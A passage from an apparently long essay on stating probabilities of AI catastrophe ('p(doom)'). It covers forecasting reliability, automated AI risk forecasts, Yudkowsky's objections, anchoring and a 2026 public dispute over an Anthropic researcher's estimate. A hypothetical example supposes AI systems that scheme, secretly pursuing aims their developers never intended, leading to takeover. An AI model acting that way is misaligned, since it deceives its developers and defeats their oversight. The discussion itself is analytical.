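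This comparison now seems too harsh for AI timelines, since forecasters have watched several years of fast progress and some of their one-year benchmark forecasts have been close to the actual results. It still seems fair for AI takeover, because none has happened that forecasters could learn from.

Some evidence also suggests that many people have no stable number to report. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of those medians must be very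 wrong, though specialists may have steadier views than the public.

### Retreating to 1%

If nobody knows the right number, a defender can still say that it surely isn't tiny, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are this high. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He is criticizing longtermism, which gives priority to improving the far future. Many longtermists rely on the hypothesis that humanity is living through a short dangerous period, after which existential risk will fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad has argued that this hypothesis is implausible and poorly supported. He says some defenders offer no new evidence in response and argue only that a small chance of its being true is enough.

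Thorstad thinks that giving such a claim a 1% probability requires justification. People can invent endless dramatic stories about the far future, such as his example of a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time, and most of these stories exclude one another. A hundred mutually exclusive stories at 1% each would add up to 100%, leaving no probability for anything else. A defender also can't keep falling back on 1%, because each time divides the expected value by a hundred. Doing so three times in one argument leaves a millionth of it.

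Ed, a character in titotal's essay, makes a similar mistake out of modesty. He knows nothing about supervolcanoes and feels it would be overconfident to rule out a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticised, objected that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works and wasn't arguing for that figure. He argued that Thorstad couldn't dismiss the hypothesis by showing that it was probably false, because when the stakes are very high, what matters is whether its probability is negligible. He also denied that Thorstad's view of what is implausible should win by default. Yetter-Chappell seems to be right about expected value, but that doesn't establish how probable the hypothesis is. Thorstad doesn't publish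 a credence in it because he doesn't think his arguments give adequate grounds for one.

Few of the numbers in AI safety writing depend on this move. Greenblatt gave his 26% in response to progress he had observed, and an estimate half as large would still matter. Thorstad's criticism applies better to a writer who gives AI takeover a probability of "at least 1%" and can't explain why it isn't one in a million.

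### Stating 0.37 and how far it might move

A more common complaint about figures like 26% is false precision, stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. One reader found even Greenblatt's 15% and 30% "basically the same number", though the odds differ by a factor of 2.4. In the main reply, Greg Lewis separates a best guess from its resilience, which is how little the person guessing expects it to change with more evidence or thought. He recommends that someone whose best guess is 0.37 write 0.37 and then state how resilient it is. They might say that another hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two, or that its standard error is about 0.1.

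Rounding 0.37 to 0.4 adds error without removing any of that uncertainty. Suppose a better-informed forecaster's number would typically differ from 0.37 by 0.1. Compared with using that number, writing 0.37 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, and writing 0.4 worsens it by 0.0109. The rounding error also grows proportionally when readers multiply numbers together. Three steps at 0.37 each multiply to about 5%, but three at 0.4 each multiply to 6.4%.

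In the "factor of two" version, a credence of 0.37 could double to 0.74 or halve to 0.185. If you thought these equally likely, your average future credence would be about 0.46, so that should already be your credence. For 0.37 to be your best guess today, you must think halving is twice as likely as doubling.

None of this answers DiGiovanni's objection, because you can't say how far your best guess might move unless you have one. Someone whose belief is a range from 0.1 to 0.6 can't report 0.37 with a standard error, because she has no reason to prefer 0.37 to 0.3 as the centre. Rounding loses information only if the digits contain some, and the tournament data showed this only for geopolitical questions that resolve fairly soon. Lewis's side can add that people have to act anyway, and that whatever they choose will look as if they based it on some probability. But a choice made by tossing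 a coin could look that way too, so the appearance doesn't show that they had a probability in mind.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

The disagreement is therefore about whether people who forecast well on questions that resolve soon also forecast well on rare, distant ones. Violet Hour gives three conditions for trusting them on the distant questions: they would have to be well calibrated on near-term questions, we would need to understand how they manage it, and the forces behind near-term events would have to resemble those behind distant ones. The best forecasters meet the first condition, at least outside AI, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

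Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on politics as well as AI capabilities, and some evidence suggests that people forecast politics less well. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisited *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo thinks people forecast AI capabilities well largely by extrapolating straight lines on graphs, and that methods like this often fail for politics.

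The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI systems to forecast such events. It uses four of the most capable models. At its launch in September, two were from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO then reports the median. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's figures from 10 September with the median answers that experts on the institute's panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

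| By | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. That's a narrow spread for this subject, but agreement between models is weak evidence that they're right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question from a survey of AI researchers. Nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine-tenths of the researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls. AIRO's models can also look up such polls.

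AI forecasters are now very good at ordinary questions. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the bots in the Metaculus contest had shrunk to about a quarter of a point per question by summer 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far this success extends to other kinds of question, and three of his open problems directly affect AIRO.

The institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse at conditional forecasting. AIRO depends on conditional forecasts for some of its results, such as the estimate that faster AI progress over the next six months would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Causal questions are harder still. If governments restrict AI mainly when it already looks dangerous, catastrophes could be more common after restrictions even if the restrictions help. The institute's researchers are studying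 the difference between conditional and causal questions in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

Alexander also worries that good forecasters, human and artificial, keep underestimating AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If the experts are right about that difference, forecasters who underestimate progress will probably also underestimate the overall risk.

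AIRO also forecasts smaller losses for epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI, such as whether total harm will pass 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. These forecasts can inform estimates of larger losses because smaller ones should happen more often, which lets people check the forecasts sooner. If a model's forecasts of smaller losses were badly wrong, its estimate of the chance that 800 million people die would be hard to trust.

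But success on small losses might say little about large ones. titotal tried a similar extrapolation for terrorism, using a record of over 13,000 attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to human extinction gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism kills everyone in the next 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The record for AI is far thinner and comes from weaker systems than the ones people fear.

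Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller AI disasters than about extinction. In 2022 their medians for extinction by AI differed about eightfold. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. The overall chance of one by then is therefore roughly one in six, so even these forecasts may go untested for years.

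## The objection that numbers mislead readers and displace reasons

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) accept the use of credences. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote LessWrong's standard account of probability as a state of mind and also warned readers against turning a feeling into something that looks like a calculated probability. He later declined to put probabilities on AI timelines because he feared that his "verbalized probabilities" would be "stupider" than his intuitions.

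By his own account, he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) figures. A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, reproduces his five complaints:

1. The probability worth knowing is one that assumes a particular course of action.
2. People who give the same number may have very different ideas of how things will go.
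3. The numbers are rough log-odds at best, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage it. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, 1% to 10% is a much bigger step than 50% to 60%.)
4. Most people have never trained in calibration, so they can't give such a number meaningfully.
5. In practice the number works like "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the factual questions underneath.

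An invented example shows how much a single number can leave out. Ann thinks there's a 40% chance that AI systems will scheme, meaning that they secretly work towards aims their developers never intended. If they do, she puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% if companies are racing and 20% if the leading company can spend three years on safety first. If they don't, she puts it at 5% either way. Her chance of takeover is therefore 23% with a race and 11% with the three years of safety work. She thinks the two situations are equally likely, so her overall probability of takeover, or p(doom), is 17%. Ben's p(doom) is also 17%, but he thinks the three years would change nothing, so he and Ann disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile.

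One commenter on the post replied that P(AI takeover) is reasonable to ask about, and that it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving an overall probability. But the commenter most valued probabilities that are conditional on both how misaligned the systems are and what strategy is used to deal with it, as Ann's 50% and 20% are. This preference is close to Yudkowsky's first complaint.

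Yudkowsky's fear for his intuitions has some support from other fields. In *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, Michael Aird (writing as MichaelA, 2020) retells the story of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception. An interviewer eventually worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet, because the fire was in a basement nobody knew about. A quick formula based on heat and construction would have left out the quiet. But people develop intuitions like that only where patterns are stable and feedback is fast and clear. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about AI takeover, so if Yudkowsky's numbers would be poor, his unspoken intuitions may be poor too.

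### Whether the number crowds out the argument

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he wasn't very confident in his answer, and that habitually asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are. A commenter on the same LessWrong post leaves numbers out of posts because about half the replies would then be about the number instead of the point. The commenter also compares a credence to an average, arguing that two people who both say "seven" will assume they agree even if they averaged completely different things.

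Greenblatt's posts are a partial counterexample to this objection. Some readers who questioned the 6% probability he gave Anthropic's prediction immediately raised the underlying disagreement, which was about METR's time horizons. But he had published definitions and milestones with the number, and a p(doom) stated without them gives readers much less to argue about.

Defenders think a stated probability can at least start the argument by prompting the question "why?" According to *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an answer below 1% from someone at an AI company suggests that the person hasn't met the main arguments, while an answer of 80% means the conversation can move on to what that person should do. The post doesn't consider that someone who answers below 1% may have met the arguments and found them weak. The writer answers about 80% but admits to being uncalibrated and doesn't want the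 term "p(doom)" to spread.

Even very rough, poorly calibrated probabilities can reveal a large disagreement. On the interview show *Doom Debates*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%. The host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. The figures don't show who is right.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter, 1a3orn, asked whose policy he meant and why it had to be a single one. Another couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The answer would be very different for each, so Yudkowsky's question seems to need a probability as well.

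### Anchoring and overconfidence

A published number may also influence readers' own estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

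Aird illustrates this worry with Jason Schukraft, a researcher who argued against publishing estimates of how likely various invertebrates are to be sentient. Hardly any serious estimates existed, so readers would probably anchor on his. Aird thinks the objection has merit, mainly as a case against making figures public. It applies less well to p(doom), because published figures range from nearly zero to 99.99%, although many people only ever see one of them.

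The public's estimates move easily. When the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its extinction question for college graduates, their median fell 600,000-fold. The institute added examples of rare events and changed the answer format at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to anchoring. Some people may have struggled to write a tiny number as a percentage. The forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament, by contrast, mostly kept their own figures. Anchoring is probably a bigger problem for people who have no view yet.

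*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, tested the related objection that numbers cause overconfidence. It reported survey experiments on national security professionals. Contrary to critics' fears, respondents who read assessments with numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information. But when respondents had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate estimators.

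This fits Yudkowsky's complaint about people with no training in calibration, and suggests that the danger is greater for the person producing the number than for the person reading it. But none of these experiments used readers of AI safety writing, and deciding whether to back a risky operation is very different from hearing that everyone may die.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

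*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by the next day, and judged that Hubinger's support had made the warning far more explosive. Nobody can say how much of that effect came from the percentage and how much from a safety lead saying that his industry's product might kill everyone. Axios explained that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but that to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

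The figure changed as people repeated it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) turned it into a "non-zero chance". The summary of *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "greater than" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the original sentence. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly, but a few lines later gave his deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

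Critics then accused him of passing off a hunch as science. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has about extinction by AI. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, thought such figures were confusing an already anxious public debate.

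Taken literally, the charge is unfair to Hubinger, who wrote "I personally think". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that his estimate was personal, not a company forecast. Other insiders are just as open about the limits of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". AI researchers have also underestimated AI progress less than the public has, so Shendruk goes too far in saying that experts guess no better than anyone else, though that may be true of extinction.

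Valentine (2026) made the better version of the charge in November, in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. Most probabilities that people see in everyday life, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from some well-understood procedure. When an expert states a probability about his own field, listeners assume that it came from such a procedure too, and they update further than they would on a guess. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that he guessed. His client would be angry, even if the adviser had sincerely reported his credence.

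Sincerity isn't a full answer, because it doesn't explain where the 10% came from. When sceptics called the warnings marketing ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market flotations, Drake Thomas, another safety researcher at Anthropic, replied, "I promise you, we are actually just fucking scared." That reply addresses the motive, though Wright still suspected that the companies benefit from making AI sound otherworldly.

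The number did displace at least one reason. Hubinger had also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and outsiders can question the company about that without having to settle the probability. Gold and Wright both discussed the 10%, but neither mentioned his statement about the plan.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) questions whether the "ritual exchange" of such figures is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or preventing extinction. He borrows a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped them. An accurate p(doom) could be useless in the same way if it didn't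 show what to prevent. But the planners did need to know whether demand would grow at all, and someone deciding whether extinction by AI deserves attention similarly needs a rough figure.

### Which event each number described

Press accounts listed Hubinger's figure beside others as if they all measured the same thing.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
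| Hubinger, earlier | About 80% | "Existential risk from AI" | None |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Dario Amodei, earlier | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None |

Hubinger's two figures, 80% and "above 10%", are compatible, but Wright reports both as Hubinger's p(doom), and a reader could easily conclude that Hubinger had become much more optimistic. The 80% is for existential catastrophe, which philosophers define as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes a future where people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so the 80% covers more outcomes than the other figure, and it has no time limit. "Above 10%" is also only a minimum.

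The 10–25% range given by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also covers outcomes other than extinction. It dates from a 2023 interview in which he spoke of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and he counted people misusing AI as well as the AI itself going wrong. Shendruk lists the range under p(doom), defined as the probability of human extinction. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks extinction by AI is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he gave Hubinger credit for at least being clear about the event.

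Many of his colleagues are less clear. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

People inside the field confuse one another too. In an example from a comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that AI will very probably take power away from humans. Bob says his is 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone. Bob also thinks humans are 95% likely to lose power, but he accepts this in exchange for progress. Alice concludes that he thinks humans are only 5% likely to lose power. They seem to disagree about how likely this is, when they actually disagree about whether it would be acceptable, which they never discuss.

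Leaving out the date causes similar trouble. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without saying by when. Pinker then supplies the year 2027, which *AI 2027* had given as the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive. In the scenario, which Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

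### Better ways to state the risk

The simplest remedy is to state which event the probability refers to and the deadline. Careless readers may still misreport the estimate, as happened to Hubinger, who stated both in two short sentences, but anyone who checks the original can find the mistake.

Stating the policy that a number assumes would help with Yudkowsky's first complaint, but people disagree about which condition to use. The LessWrong post that reproduced his complaints suggests separating the overall risk from the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter objected that the conditional figure could be far too high, because developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, and that somebody will always quote it as the overall forecast. Maxwell made a small version of the opposite mistake by adding "without proper safeguards",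 a condition that the speaker didn't state.

The same post recommends ranges for people whose calibration doesn't justify a single figure. An honest range may be very wide. If someone says 10% but thinks the odds could be ten times higher or lower, the range runs from about 1% to 53%. That still rules out one in a million, which matters in an argument with someone who thinks the subject is silly.

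Writers can also leave out the number. Gold wants researchers to explain only how things could go wrong, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* suggests phrases such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" for a general audience. A reader replied that this invites the answer that all technologies are risky and everyone is still alive, which is hard to rebut without talking about probabilities. Leaving out the number can also be less candid. If Hubinger had said only that AI poses "serious risks", few people would have guessed that he meant a greater than one-in-ten chance of everyone dying within ten years.

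Valentine considers several compromises and finds a drawback in each. A speaker can say that no good model exists, that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, and that if forced he would say 20%. This is accurate, but people who quote him usually leave out the caveats. He can cite the median from a survey of researchers, which is factually correct but isn't his own answer. Or he can decline to give a number and say the risk is far too high, which conveys very little.

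Replacing percentages with standard verbal terms can also mislead readers. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for at least 90%, "likely" for at least 66%, "unlikely" for at most 33% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. On that scale, a 15% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is correctly called "unlikely", but the word would probably reassure most readers. A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries took the panel's terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than it intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words.
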